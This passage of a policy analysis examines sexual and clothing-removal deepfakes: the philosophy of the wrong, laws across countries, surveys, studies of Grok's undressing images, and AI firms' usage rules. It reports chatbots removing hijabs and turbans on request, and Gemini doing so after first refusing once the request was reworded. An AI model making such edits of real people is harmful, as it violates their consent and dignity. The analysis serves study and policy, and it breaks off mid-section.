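*Creating Sexually Explicit Deepfakes* (McGlynn and Toparlak, 2024) rejects the comparison with fantasy because a digital file, unlike a fantasy, can reach other people through malice, accident or hacking. Öhman's thought experiment assumes this can't happen, but with real files it can. In 2025 the security researcher Jeremiah Fowler found an unprotected database of more than 90,000 files, many of them explicit, belonging to GenNomis, an AI image generator. Anyone who uses an online generator also sends the woman's photograph to a company, which may keep both the photograph and the result. To keep the picture to himself, a man would have to run the model on his own computer.

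The risk of a leak is a good reason for a legal rule, since the law also punishes drunk drivers who get home safely. But it explains less well why making the picture is wrong. The risk shrinks as security improves, but someone who objects to picture C would probably still object if the man kept it on a computer with no internet connection.

McGlynn and Toparlak also ask why a man's interest in his fantasy should outweigh a woman's sexual autonomy. This assumes that picture C infringes her autonomy and an ordinary fantasy doesn't, but Öhman's dilemma puts that difference in doubt. Their comparison with voyeurism is more helpful, and it also supports the sexual autonomy account. *The ‘new voyeurism’* (2025) proposes treating the creation of sexual deepfakes as a modern form of voyeurism. Most countries punish voyeurs even if the victim never knows, so it can't be a general rule that people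 are wronged only by what they find out.

Other harms depend on a woman knowing that such a picture exists or might exist. One woman, whose photograph someone had altered, said that the original now "feels like the picture of an assault". Other women fear that someone they know might make such a picture. In one 2024 survey of women, 91% considered deepfaking a threat to women's safety. The woman in picture C can't be distressed by a file she has never heard of, but she can share the general fear, which exists because nobody can be sure that no such file exists.

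Benn (2025), in *Deepfakes, Pornography and Consent*, tries to show that making picture C wrongs this particular woman. Benn begins with real images. If a couple have sex in a rented apartment and the host films them with a hidden camera, the host wrongs them even though they consented to the sex. Making a sexual image of someone therefore requires consent separate from consent to the sex.

Benn identifies two connections that can make an image "of" someone. People may recognize her in it, or it may derive from light that a camera recorded when she stood in front of the lens. Resemblance alone isn't enough. The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined an ant whose trail in the sand happens to look like Winston Churchill, and argued that the ant hasn't depicted him, because it has no connection to him. A photograph does have such a connection, even if it is too blurred for anyone to identify the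 person. Photographers have retouched portraits since Victorian times, and the results are still pictures of the people who sat for them. Benn concludes that editing a photograph doesn't remove the need for consent, and that adding sexual content to an innocent one creates a new need for it.

Benn admits that the connection can be too weak, for instance if an artist takes only the color of one pixel from someone's photograph. Picture C is far from that limit because it shows the woman's recognizable face and was made from her photograph. She also doesn't lose her claim by accepting a website's terms of service. Few people read those terms or can realistically refuse them, and Benn doubts that anyone can give blanket consent to sexual uses in advance.

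Benn's requirement of consent for images gives the woman a complaint that doesn't depend on harm, publicity or what other men do. But a fantasy can also be recognizably about her and derive from having seen her, and Benn doesn't explain why a mental image should be exempt.

Perhaps the exemption for fantasy is what needs explaining. People can't fully control what comes into their minds, and a rule against private thoughts would leave them nowhere to be free of other people's judgment. Neither reason applies to a man who uploads a photograph and types a request. On this view, there may be something self-serving about using another person in a fantasy, but we tolerate it for the sake of freedom of thought. The man in picture C can't claim the same tolerance simply because he is alone. This answer doesn't settle the cases in between, such as private drawings and diaries, which most legal systems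 sensibly leave alone.

Even if making picture C is wrong, it need not be a crime. Karaian, a criminologist at Carleton University in Canada, objects to equating deepfake pornography with misogyny and sexual harm, and to the demand for new criminal laws. The Centre for Free Expression's *Indicting Deepfakes* (2023) presents such pictures partly as sexual fantasy. It warns that new offenses could marginalize people with unusual sexual tastes and lead to more surveillance and prosecution of racialized and marginalized men. These are serious objections to any law that sends police to search private devices, but they have little bearing on whether the woman has a complaint. An AI company can also refuse to make the picture without searching anyone's home.

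### Sharing, making, keeping and looking

Legislators have made very different choices about which act to punish. *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill* (Bailie, 2026), a briefing for Northern Ireland's legislature, compares offenses involving sexual deepfakes of adults. The table uses its figures, except for the English prison terms, which reflect the general limit for magistrates and the aggravated sharing offenses.

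| Jurisdiction | Acts covered | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|
| United States, federal | Publishing or threatening to publish | 2 years |
| Canada | Distributing; some threats to distribute | 10 years |
| Ireland | Distributing, publishing or threatening to, with intent to harm or recklessness | 7 years |
| Australia, federal | Transmitting | 6 years, or 7 if the offender also made or altered the material |
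| England and Wales | Creating or requesting; sharing | 6 months; up to 2 years for sharing with certain motives |
| Texas | Producing or distributing | 1 year |
| Florida | Generating or soliciting; possessing with intent to promote maliciously | 5 years |
| Netherlands | Making or possessing; distributing | 1 year; 2 years |
| South Korea | Creating; possessing, buying, saving or watching | 7 years; 3 years |

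The acts each law covers are a better guide to how seriously a country takes the wrong than the maximum sentence, which also reflects the country's general sentencing habits. The man in picture C commits no offense under the first four laws.

The American TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed on May 19, 2025, is the clearest example of a law about publication. For a deepfake of an adult, prosecutors must show that the person didn't consent to publication and that the publisher intended or caused harm, including psychological or reputational harm. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown or someone acting for them, and to make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this removal duty, but it doesn't apply to picture C because no platform is displaying it.

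American constitutional law is one reason for caution about banning private pictures. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Supreme Court held that a state can't punish someone merely for possessing obscene films at home. It later allowed bans on possessing child sexual abuse material, because those bans protect the children shown. A state that punishes someone for making picture C could similarly argue that it is protecting the woman depicted, although no camera recorded any abuse of her. Texas and Florida have nevertheless made it a crime to produce such pictures.

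The EU's directive on violence against women, adopted in 2024, also concentrates on publication. Member states have until June 2027 to make it a crime to share sexual deepfakes without consent or threaten to do so, with a maximum sentence of at least one year. The directive covers making a picture only if the maker then makes it accessible to the public in a way likely to cause serious harm. *The Weaponisation of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025) criticizes both this limit and the directive's failure to cover fakes that show nudity without sexual activity. The directive sets a minimum, so countries can go further, as the Netherlands already does.

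In 2022 England's Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, recommended against making it a crime simply to create an intimate image of someone without consent. In April 2024 the government proposed such a crime, but only for people who wanted to cause distress or humiliation or to obtain sexual gratification. McGlynn and Toparlak objected that motives are hard to prove, that the motive makes no difference to the woman, and that makers could say they were joking. One popular undressing app was already advertised as humor. Under the law Parliament passed in 2025, making such an image is a crime if the person shown did not consent and the maker did not reasonably believe they had, whatever the motive.

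This is close to the sexual autonomy account, and it covers picture C directly. Police will rarely discover such a picture unless they search a device for another reason or the man tells someone. The offense can still affect the companies that supply the tools. McGlynn and Toparlak report that the largest sexual deepfake site and an undressing app blocked British visitors after the 2024 proposal, before any creation offense existed.

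Dutch law punishes anyone who intentionally and unlawfully makes or has a sexual image of another person. A court first applied it to a sexual deepfake in November 2023 and sentenced the maker to 180 hours of community service. He had also distributed the video, so the case didn't test whether a court would punish someone for a picture that stayed private.

South Korea's law is the broadest of these. Prosecutors no longer have to prove that the maker of a sexual deepfake meant to distribute it, and people who only keep or watch one can also go to prison. *My Body is Not Your Porn* (Cha, Jang and colleagues, 2026) describes how journalists in 2024 exposed networks of Telegram chat rooms where people made and shared such deepfakes, often of classmates or colleagues. The victims came from more than 500 schools. That September, 6,000 women protested in Seoul and demanded that the state punish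 "creators, distributors, and viewers alike", and parliament changed the law within days.

Cha and colleagues argue that technology has made this kind of abuse steadily harder for victims to notice. A woman might find a camera hidden in a changing room, but she has no way to find a file that a colleague made from her profile photograph. An offense that depends on her distress or her complaint would miss most such files. The case for punishing people who view a shared picture is that they add to an audience the woman never agreed to, and that their demand encourages others to make more. Neither reason applies when the only viewer is the man who made the picture, so the case against him has to rest on the act of making it.

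### How people judge making and viewing

Public opinion gives some support to judging private deepfakes differently from shared ones. In 2024 Natalie Grace Brigham and colleagues asked 315 people in the United States how acceptable it would be for someone to make a deepfake of them without their consent, varying what it showed, who made it and what the maker did with it. As Fontana and colleagues summarize, respondents strongly opposed both making and sharing such content, especially if it showed a sexual act, but they objected more to sharing. Some were more tolerant of people who only sought the content out. Answers also varied with the respondent's gender, views on sexual consent and relationship to the imagined maker.

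*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2025) notes that people in Rebecca Umbach's ten-country survey were also more lenient toward viewing. In a British survey that the police commissioned from Crest Advisory in 2025, 13% of 1,700 respondents saw nothing wrong with making and sharing sexual deepfakes without consent, and another 12% were neutral. The question combined making and sharing, so the answers can't show what people think of picture C.

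The American results fit the view that making such a picture is wrong and that sharing it makes the wrong worse. They fit less well with the view that the wrong depends entirely on an audience, because then an unshared picture should hardly bother anyone. But the respondents were judging a picture they had been asked to imagine, which is a little like knowing that it exists. Some may also have assumed that the maker would eventually share it.

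### Did the American law reduce the supply?

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro studied activity on three websites after two events in the spring of 2025. The House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act on April 28, after the president had said he would sign it. A week later MrDeepfakes, one of the best-known sites for sexual deepfakes, shut down after losing a service provider. Activity on other sites should have fallen if the new law frightened people, and risen if MrDeepfakes users moved to them.

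The researchers counted weekly posts in each site's sexual deepfake section from November 2024 to September 2025. To estimate what would have happened without the two events, they used a synthetic control, a weighted average of the same site's other pornographic sections that had followed a similar path before the events. They then measured how far the deepfake section differed from that average.

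Activity rose on all three sites. On a large forum that the researchers call Website A, the deepfake section gained about 737 more posts a week than the comparison predicted, and 111 more new or returning contributors. On Website B, the AI-generated category received about 103 more posts a week than predicted, though two related categories showed no significant change. A request board on the anonymous forum 4chan received about 3,294 more posts a week than predicted.

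These results are good evidence against a quick deterrent effect, but weaker evidence that the law or the shutdown caused the increase. The two events came too close together to separate their effects. The rise on Website A began in March, around the time of a British compliance deadline, and 4chan had been offline for much of April. Image generators were also improving, which could have made AI-made content grow faster than other pornography even without a new law. The data end in September 2025, eight months before platforms had to comply with the 48-hour rule, so they can't show whether enforced removal works.

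The study also shows that making a picture often involves a second person. The researchers read the titles and text of 1,000 opening posts on the 4chan board and classified 86.1% as requests for sexual fakes. Users posted photographs of women they described as girlfriends, wives, coworkers or classmates, and strangers returned altered versions in the same thread. A man who asks for a picture this way has already exposed the woman to an audience. England's offense of requesting an intimate image applies to him even if he never shares the result, while the TAKE IT DOWN Act applies more naturally to the stranger who posts it. If he sends the same request to an AI model instead, he involves no stranger who could be prosecuted and leaves no thread that others could find.

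## Who decides which pictures are intimate?

Most offenses involving sexual deepfakes, whether they punish making or sharing, apply only to pictures that count as sexual or intimate. In picture D, someone has altered a photograph to remove a woman's headscarf. The picture is not intimate if the definition covers only nudity or sex, but it is if the definition covers whatever this particular woman keeps covered in public.

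Two popular AI tools seem to follow the first definition. SmarterArticles' *Unveiled by a Prompt* (2026) describes a test that the Guardian journalist Johana Bhuiyan published on October 1, 2026. She gave several chatbots a picture of a woman in a hijab and asked them to remove the headscarf. ChatGPT and Grok removed it. Google's Gemini first refused to remove head coverings without consent, but it uncovered the woman's hair when Bhuiyan asked for a more "western" look. Anthropic's Claude, which can't edit images, answered that it wouldn't have made the change anyway. ChatGPT also removed a Sikh man's turban and a nun's habit. But ChatGPT and Grok refused to remove a woman's dress, and ChatGPT explained that this would expose her body. The picture of the woman in the hijab was AI-generated, so removing her hijab exposed no real person, and a handful of requests can't show how consistently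 each tool behaves.

### Australia: what a person always wears in public

Australian law uses both definitions. The Online Safety Act (Australian Government, 2021) describes three kinds of intimate image. The first shows a person's private parts, and the second shows a private activity such as showering or sex. The third shows, or appears to show, someone without religious or cultural attire, if their religious or cultural background leads them to wear such attire consistently whenever they are in public. All three kinds include altered pictures and require circumstances in which an ordinary reasonable person would expect privacy.

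eSafety's *Image-Based Abuse Scheme Regulatory Guidance* (2025), from the country's online safety regulator, gives the examples of a Muslim woman who always wears a niqab (a veil that covers the face) in public and a Sikh man who always wears a turban. The attire rule may look like a special exception for religion, but the rest of the definition also depends on who is in the picture. A woman's breasts count as private parts and a man's chest doesn't.

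The privacy condition suits a genuine photograph, such as one that a cousin took at a women-only party, better than it suits picture D. If the original photograph shows the woman on a street, the altered version shows her bareheaded on the same street, where people can't usually expect privacy. She could reply that she would never go there without her scarf, so people could only really see her hair in private. It helps her that eSafety says it will generally interpret the condition broadly and may consider how much control the person had over who could see the image. But eSafety is also unlikely to act over an image that someone deliberately put online with no way of controlling its distribution. The woman put the original online in this way, but not the altered version, and the wording leaves it unclear which of the two matters.

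The attire rule uses a woman's habits as evidence of what she wants. This usually works, but a woman who wears a scarf on most days and goes without it at work may have no claim, even if she strongly objects to the picture. A woman who covers her head because chemotherapy has left her bald has no claim either, because her reason is neither religious nor cultural. The rule can also classify a picture as intimate when the woman would be happy to share it, such as when she covers her hair only because her relatives insist. This does her little harm, because the law allows sharing with her consent. If she is an adult, her relatives generally can't complain without her authorization, so the rule doesn't give them the control that an honor rule might.

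People who share such a picture may not know that the woman normally covers her hair. The act therefore exempts them from its penalties, which can exceed 150,000 Australian dollars for an individual, if they can provide evidence that they didn't know. The regulator can still order the picture's removal, normally within 24 hours, without proof that the person who shared it was at fault.

### England and Wales: the case against a religious exception

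The Law Commission of England and Wales came to the opposite conclusion in *Intimate Image Abuse* (2022), which recommends a definition that covers sexual images, nude or partly nude images (including people in underwear), and images of people using the toilet. The definition leaves out anything ordinarily seen on a public street, such as kissing or a man's bare chest, but still covers breastfeeding. A woman's hair is an ordinary sight on an English street, so this test would exclude picture D even if the rest of the definition included it. The test relies on what most people do in public, so it is little help to a woman whose practice differs.

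The Law Commission accepted that sharing a picture of someone without their religious clothing can do serious harm, but gave several reasons for leaving such pictures out of the definition of an intimate image. It would be hard to say which pictures counted, and a definition that varied with people's beliefs could become too broad and uncertain for criminal law. A rule only for religious beliefs would be inconsistent, because people can have other reasons for considering a picture intimate. Prosecutors would also struggle to prove that the person who took or shared the picture knew it was intimate, and someone who didn't know would not be culpable enough to punish.

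Australia's act answers some of these objections. Its test is what someone regularly wears, which witnesses and other photographs can establish, and it protects people who didn't know about it. It also imposes civil penalties instead of prison, so an unclear boundary does less harm than it would in a criminal statute. The Law Commission's point about consistency is harder to answer, as the case of the woman who has had chemotherapy shows.

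Knowledge is much easier to prove with AI-made pictures. Someone who shares a genuine photograph of a bareheaded woman may never have seen her in a scarf. A man who asks an image model to remove her scarf has seen it, and can hardly say he didn't realize he was uncovering something. He might still not know that she wears it every day.

During the Law Commission's consultation, Clare McGlynn and Erika Rackley (2021) called for a wider definition to better protect black and minoritized women. Women's and faith groups (EVAW and Faith and VAWG Coalition, 2021) emphasized that each woman, including those who practice religious modesty, should control her own intimate life. They also warned against a law wide enough to cover everything unethical. According to the Law Commission's *Taking, making and sharing intimate images without consent*, the government accepted the Commission's recommendations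 and put a number of them into the Online Safety Act 2023.

In 2025 a House of Commons committee reopened the question. Arab News' *Non-consensual possession of images of Muslim women without hijabs could become offense* reports that the committee wanted the law to cover "culturally intimate" material. Its examples included a picture of a woman without her hijab and one of a person with an arm around someone else. The first shows something the woman keeps covered, while the second may show something the person hides only from relatives who would punish them for it.

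The Law Commission discussed pictures of people drinking alcohol, or kissing someone from another community, under honor-based abuse, separately from intimate images, and asked the government to consider whether the law should do more about them. That distinction seems right, because if the definition of an intimate image included any picture that could put someone in danger from relatives, the strictest families would decide how far it extended. A law against deliberately exposing people to violence could protect a woman pictured drinking wine without classifying the picture as intimate. British ministers are now considering further measures, and on December 2, 2026 they asked for evidence about newer kinds of degrading online behavior (Ministry of Justice's *Call for evidence launched into online image abuse* (2026)).

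Some definitions are narrower than the Law Commission's. The American TAKE IT DOWN Act mainly applies to images of exposed private parts and sexually explicit conduct, so it may not cover a picture of a woman in her underwear. The EU's directive on violence against women is even narrower and excludes nudity without sexual activity. Narrow definitions have the advantage of being easier to apply. A moderator with 48 hours to decide can apply the American one by looking at the picture, but applying Australia's attire rule requires finding out how the woman normally dresses.

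### Headscarves and saris on Grok

Users were asking Grok for pictures like D during the scandal of January 2026. Tenbarge's *Grok Is Being Used to Mock and Strip Women in Hijabs* reports that WIRED reviewed 500 images Grok generated between January 6 and January 9. In about 5% of them, or roughly 25, a user had made Grok remove a woman's religious or cultural clothing, such as a hijab, sari or nun's habit, or put such clothing on her. That small number gives only a rough idea of how common the practice was. According to the article, which is also recorded in the AI Incident Database's *Report 7081* (2026), women of color bear a disproportionate share of this abuse, but WIRED's count alone can't establish that.

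Many saris leave part of the midriff bare, so a woman can consider herself modestly dressed in one while showing more skin than someone in a T-shirt. If a user replaces her sari with a T-shirt and shorts, the new picture may cover her midriff but expose legs that she never shows in public. A moderator who measured total bare skin could easily misjudge what the edit did to her.

The attire rule also has a gap, because it covers only the absence of clothing. If a user puts a hijab on a woman who doesn't wear one, to mock her or Muslims generally, the picture reveals nothing and she has no claim under that rule. The dignity account explains the wrong better, since the user has used her body to express an insult. But adding religious dress can be harmless, as when an actor tries out a costume, so a blanket ban on it would be a mistake.

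### What users asked Grok to make

Fontana and colleagues at Delft University of Technology published the fullest study of these pictures in November 2026. X had refused their request for official research access, so they used ten accounts of their own to sample Grok's public replies at random times between February 19 and March 27. They collected about 2 million conversations. Grok had generated an image in 51,477 of them, and the pictures in 50,041 of those were still available when they did their analysis.

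The researchers used an open AI model, Qwen3.5, to search every conversation for cases where a user had asked for an intimate image of a real person and Grok had made one. The model flagged 2,643 cases. One researcher checked them all by hand and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of all conversations. In 57 of the confirmed cases, the user claimed to be the person in the picture. Excluding those lowers the share to 2.94%. The wording of a request is only a hint about consent, since a user can pose as the person depicted or have a friend's permission.

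This abuse continued throughout the five weeks, peaking at slightly over 6% of conversations on one day. The confirmed cases came from 839 users, nine of whom accounted for a fifth of the total. X had announced its restrictions before the study began, so they didn't end the practice. The researchers couldn't determine whether it became less common, because they had no comparable data from before January.

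The researchers sorted the requests with a program that groups texts by theme. The program used written summaries of the conversations, so the figures describe what users asked for, not how explicit the resulting images were. The shares add up to more than 100% because three quarters of the conversations involved at least two kinds of edit.

| Kind of edit | Share of the 1,526 conversations |
|---|---|
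| Make clothing more revealing | 60.4% |
| Change to a sexualized outfit | 54.1% |
| Remove clothing or increase nudity | 42.2% |
| Swap in a particular costume | 28.4% |
| Add effects, props or another person | 25.5% |
| Change the pose or viewing angle | 20.2% |
| Change the material or make it transparent | 14.7% |
| Enlarge a part of the body | 10.3% |
| Alter the cut of a garment | 9.9% |
| Replace clothing with swimwear | 5.2% |
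| Alter facial features or expression | 5.1% |

Fewer than half of the conversations were classed as removing clothing or increasing nudity, and that category includes requests to undo a few buttons. A law that covers only pictures showing uncovered private parts would therefore probably miss many of these pictures. The Law Commission's definition would cover more of them. It includes any picture that a reasonable person would consider sexual as a whole, so a costume and a suggestive pose might be enough.

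The abuse had a single target in 85.9% of the conversations. About 81% of the people targeted appeared to be women. Content creators made up 25.1% of targets, celebrities 23.9%, private individuals 22.7% and politicians 5.3%. These role figures are unreliable because the AI model that assigned the roles was right in only 52% of the cases the researchers checked. The targets came from many countries, and Elon Musk was among those who appeared most often.

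To test how well people agreed, three of the researchers also independently judged the same 200 conversations, half of which the model had flagged. On a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, they scored 0.725 on whether the user had requested an intimate image of a real person and 0.736 on whether Grok had made it, which is substantial agreement. Some of the disputes were about facts, such as whether the picture showed a real person or whether the original image was missing. Others were about whether a picture was intimate at all, or whether an edit had made it more so. All three researchers worked on the same project with the same instructions, so people can evidently disagree about what counts as intimate without coming from different cultures.

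Fontana and colleagues also acknowledge that they may have missed culturally specific forms of intimacy because they let the judges decide what "intimate" meant. A conversation in which Grok removed a headscarf would have counted only if the AI model and then the researcher considered the result intimate. The 3% figure therefore doesn't measure how often Grok made pictures like D. WIRED's 5% is not a substitute, because it comes from an earlier period and includes clothing that users added.

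### Agreement that it is wrong

Someone who sees nothing intimate in picture D may still believe that nobody should publish intimate pictures without consent. That person disagrees with the woman about what the rule covers. Someone else may agree that the picture is intimate but see nothing wrong with publishing it without consent, which means rejecting the rule itself. Surveys have mostly tested whether people reject the rule.

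*Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery* (Umbach, Henry and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 16,693 adults in Australia, Belgium, Denmark, France, Mexico, the Netherlands, Poland, South Korea, Spain and the United States in May and June 2023. Only 28.1% knew even a little about deepfake pornography, so the questionnaire first explained it. Respondents then rated, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7, how far they agreed that people shouldn't get upset if someone made a fake video of them, such as fake porn, without permission. The national averages ranged from 1.4 to 1.8.

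The difference between men and women on this question was 0.34 points, almost as large as the difference between the most and least tolerant countries. Men were also less inclined than women to criminalize any of the deepfake behaviors. On a scale from -2 (definitely should not be a crime) to 2 (definitely should be), respondents overall rated sharing a deepfake of an ordinary person 0.68 points higher than viewing one. They rated paying someone to make one 0.33 points higher than making it oneself. Ratings were almost the same whether or not the victim was a celebrity.

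Respondents could also add comments, and in these the countries seemed further apart. About 61% of the analyzed French comments condemned deepfake pornography, compared with 26% of the South Korean ones. This is weak evidence of a cultural difference, because only 7.8% of respondents left a usable comment and the two researchers who classified the comments agreed only slightly more often than chance would predict.

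In the survey, 2.2% of respondents said that someone had made, shared or threatened to share a deepfake pornographic video of them, and 1.8% admitted doing one of these things to someone else. Australia had the highest rate of people reporting that this had been done to them, at 3.7%. Men were about twice as likely as women to say that someone had made such a video of them (1.6% against 0.7%), although women were the large majority of the people targeted in the Delft study. Both results can be correct, since the survey counted only videos that victims knew about, and the Delft study counted public edits on one platform.

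These results suggest that people in quite different countries agree that sexual deepfakes made without consent are wrong. They are much weaker evidence of where people think intimacy begins, because the questions were about pornography, which nearly everyone considers intimate. None of the ten countries has a Muslim majority, and none is in South Asia, where many women wear saris. The women in Pakistan and its diaspora whom Chayn interviewed had a much broader idea of what is intimate, and one of them included her face.

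More recent surveys leave the same gap. *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (2025), a multinational study, found that almost a quarter of respondents had experienced abuse involving intimate images. Threats to share them were the most common form and altered images the least common, though according to the study, victims may not know when someone has secretly made a picture. The study did not measure which pictures respondents would call intimate. The three-country experiment on blame by Eaton and colleagues does not fill the gap either, because it used only sexual deepfakes.

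In *Violation of my body*, Brigham, Wei and colleagues came closer to testing the boundary because they varied what the imagined deepfake showed. However, they surveyed only people in the United States. A better test would show people in several countries a picture like D and tell only half of them that the woman always covers her hair in public. If those told this objected much more than the others, most of the disagreement would be about what the picture exposes. If they still saw nothing wrong, they would be rejecting her right to decide who sees her hair.

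## Which framing do AI companies and platforms write into their rules?

A company that runs an image model has to decide in advance which pictures of real people the model will make, and most companies put these decisions into two kinds of document. A usage policy is part of the contract with the user, and the company can close the account of anyone who breaks it. A refusal policy determines which requests the model declines. The man who makes picture A can therefore break his contract even if the model makes the picture he asks for.

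### OpenAI's two rules on likeness

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, place the main rule on likenesses under the heading "Respect privacy". The rule forbids using someone's likeness "without their consent in ways that could confuse authenticity". A separate list, headed "Protect people", bans "non-consensual intimate content" and groups defamation with threats, intimidation and harassment.

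The likeness rule is under a privacy heading, but its test is closer to defamation, because a user breaks it only if the picture could pass for genuine. The label on picture B would probably satisfy this rule, but the ban on intimate content still covers the picture. That ban also covers picture C, since OpenAI doesn't limit it to pictures that users share. The fabricated bribe in picture E breaks both the likeness rule and the ban on defamation. OpenAI doesn't define "intimate" in this document, so a user who edits out a woman's headscarf and labels the result as AI-made may break neither the likeness rule nor the ban on intimate content.

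OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) are much broader. Users of its image and video tools may not reproduce "the likeness of any person without express consent and all necessary rights". "Necessary rights" is licensing language, and it fits picture F, where the advertiser would need whatever rights the actor's heirs hold. The rule has no exception for labelled images or jokes, so read literally it also forbids a caricature of a prime minister. Companies often draft such terms broadly to make users responsible for any legal trouble, so the wording is weak evidence that OpenAI thinks of a face as property.

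For synthetic voices, OpenAI requires the same consent and also requires customers to disclose that the speech is AI-generated. Under these rules, consent doesn't excuse deception, which fits Rothman's view that consent and deception raise separate questions.

### What OpenAI tells its models

OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company intends its models to behave, ranks instructions by authority. Nobody can override a root rule in a conversation, but users can change many of the defaults. A rule's rank therefore gives some idea of how important OpenAI considers the interest it protects.

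OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which the company has since replaced, had a root rule on privacy, but it concerned information. The model could give out a mayor's office number but not her personal cell phone number, and none of the rule's examples involved a fake picture. Other root rules required respect for creators' intellectual property and banned content that demeans people for characteristics such as religion or gender. The ban is the closest of these rules to dignity as equal worth, and it would apply to a user who puts a hijab on a woman in an image to mock Muslims.

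The rule against abusing or harassing an individual was only a default. OpenAI illustrated it with a short, balding professor who asks the model to make fun of him. A default makes sense when the user is also the target, but less so when the user wants to humiliate someone else, who has no chance to object. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) still described the policy against abuse as a default with less authority than the hard rules.

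Sexual deepfakes came up only in a comment on erotica, where OpenAI said it was exploring a mode for adults while drawing "a hard line" against such deepfakes. Under another rule, the model could transform material that the user supplied, even if it would normally refuse to produce such material, and it was to assume that the user had permission to provide it. That rule would not allow picture A, because the model could not add new disallowed content and the sexual scene in the picture is new.

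The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human values to judge situations their instructions don't address. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the values as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Care includes attention to the people affected and to relevant social norms. The woman in picture D is certainly affected, but her community's norms may differ from those of the user's community.

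Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the spec's explanation of what root rules are for now puts more emphasis on preventing violations of the law and the exposure of private personal information. He considers the new version philosophically similar to the old. A rule against exposing private information still fits AI-made images of a person's body poorly, because the body shown is fake.

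### Anthropic, Google and xAI

Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its model Claude includes privacy, intellectual property and human dignity in a long, unranked list of considerations to weigh. It thus covers three of the four accounts and leaves Claude to judge how much each matters in a particular case. Anthropic's September 2025 usage policy was more definite about sex, banning sexually explicit content in general. Claude doesn't edit photographs, so this rule mainly affects writing. A sexually explicit story about a real woman would break it even if she had asked for it herself.

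Google's December 2024 generative AI policy banned non-consensual intimate imagery and, separately, content made for pornography. It also banned impersonating a living or dead person without disclosure in order to deceive. A clear label would therefore excuse an impersonation but not a sexual picture. Americans in Kugler and Pace's experiment judged fakes in roughly the same way.

The acceptable use policy that xAI adopted in January 2025 prohibited violating anyone's privacy or right of publicity and "depicting likenesses of persons in a pornographic manner". The pornography rule didn't mention consent, so an adult performer who made sexual pictures of herself would break it. A user who put a stranger in a bikini could still argue that the image wasn't pornographic. The policy was already in place when Grok began generating images on X that undressed people.

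### Bans on sexual content in general

No account of the wrong done to a real person can explain a ban on sexual content that depicts no real person. In one example from the 2025 Model Spec, a user asks for a steamy story about two people having sex on a train, and the model should write a version without explicit detail. The characters are invented, so the story injures nobody's honor, privacy, dignity or property. One of OpenAI's stated goals for the document was to protect itself from "legal and reputational harm", so the reputation at stake is the company's own. Rules of this kind also resemble obscenity law.

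Efforts to limit erotic and defamatory content through model training are older than most rules on likeness. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) quotes OpenAI's statement that it had reduced the amount of "inappropriate erotic content" in GPT-4's training data. Meta listed defamation among the risks it wanted to reduce when it trained Llama 2.

A general ban protects the woman in picture A largely as a side effect. It is easy to apply because it doesn't require checking whether she exists or what she agreed to. But it also turns away adults who want sexual pictures of themselves, and a company that relaxes it needs a separate rule to protect real people. Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, report that advocates expect more abuse as companies add "spicy" and erotic modes to their chatbots.

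### Meta and the word "derogatory"

Meta has had to defend the wording of its rules in public. Its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about posts, publishes its reasoning and recommends changes. Meta must carry out the Board's rulings on individual posts but can reject its recommendations.

The Oversight Board's *Explicit AI Images of Female Public Figures* (2024) dealt with two AI-made pictures. On Instagram, an account devoted to AI images of Indian women had posted a picture of an Indian public figure, naked and seen from behind. A user reported it as pornography, but nobody at Meta reviewed the report within 48 hours, so Meta's system closed it and then closed the appeal. The other picture, from a Facebook group for AI creations, showed someone groping a naked American public figure. Meta had already stored a digital fingerprint of an identical picture, so its system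 removed this one automatically. Meta said it had relied on news reports when it stored that fingerprint, and had none about the Indian picture.

Both pictures broke Meta's bullying and harassment rule against "derogatory sexualized photoshop or drawings". The word "derogatory" suggests an attack on a woman's standing, which is closest to the honor account. But Meta told the Board that the rule covered pictures sexualized in ways the target probably didn't want and would therefore see as derogatory, so in practice Meta was already applying a test close to consent.

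The Board recommended replacing "derogatory" with "non-consensual" and moving the rule to the policy on adult sexual exploitation. It pointed out that many people who post such pictures aren't trying to harass anyone. Some want followers, money or visitors for a pornographic site, and the user who posted the American picture claimed to be entertaining people. The RATI Foundation, an Indian nonprofit that helps victims get such images removed, had never heard of Meta's rule and had been reporting the pictures under other policies.

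The Board named health, freedom from discrimination and privacy as the rights at stake. It understood privacy to include people's ability to authorize how others make and release images of them. It also rejected labels as a remedy, because the harm comes from people sharing and viewing the picture, not only from their believing it is real. The Instagram picture was an open fake, like picture B, because its hashtags already indicated that AI had made it, so this reasoning applied to it directly.

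In *Explicit AI Images Bundle* (2024), Meta agreed to replace "photoshop" with a broader term, but it expected to keep "derogatory" and to leave the rule under bullying. It argued that some political commentary is sexualized and derogatory without being exploitative, and that the heavier penalties for exploitation might be excessive there. It also objected that the exploitation policy required moderators to have a sign that the person hadn't consented, such as a vengeful caption or her own report. The bullying rule required no such sign, so a rule worded around consent might have protected fewer women.

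Meta was right that describing the wrong better could weaken the rule. But the Board had proposed solving this by treating evidence of AI manipulation as a sign that the person hadn't consented. The Board didn't want to presume a lack of consent for all intimate images, because Meta's automated tools would then remove too many legitimate ones. Meta promised to study the proposal and noted that some people share AI-altered pictures of themselves as art, entertainment or a form of empowerment.

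### The friend who reported a fake

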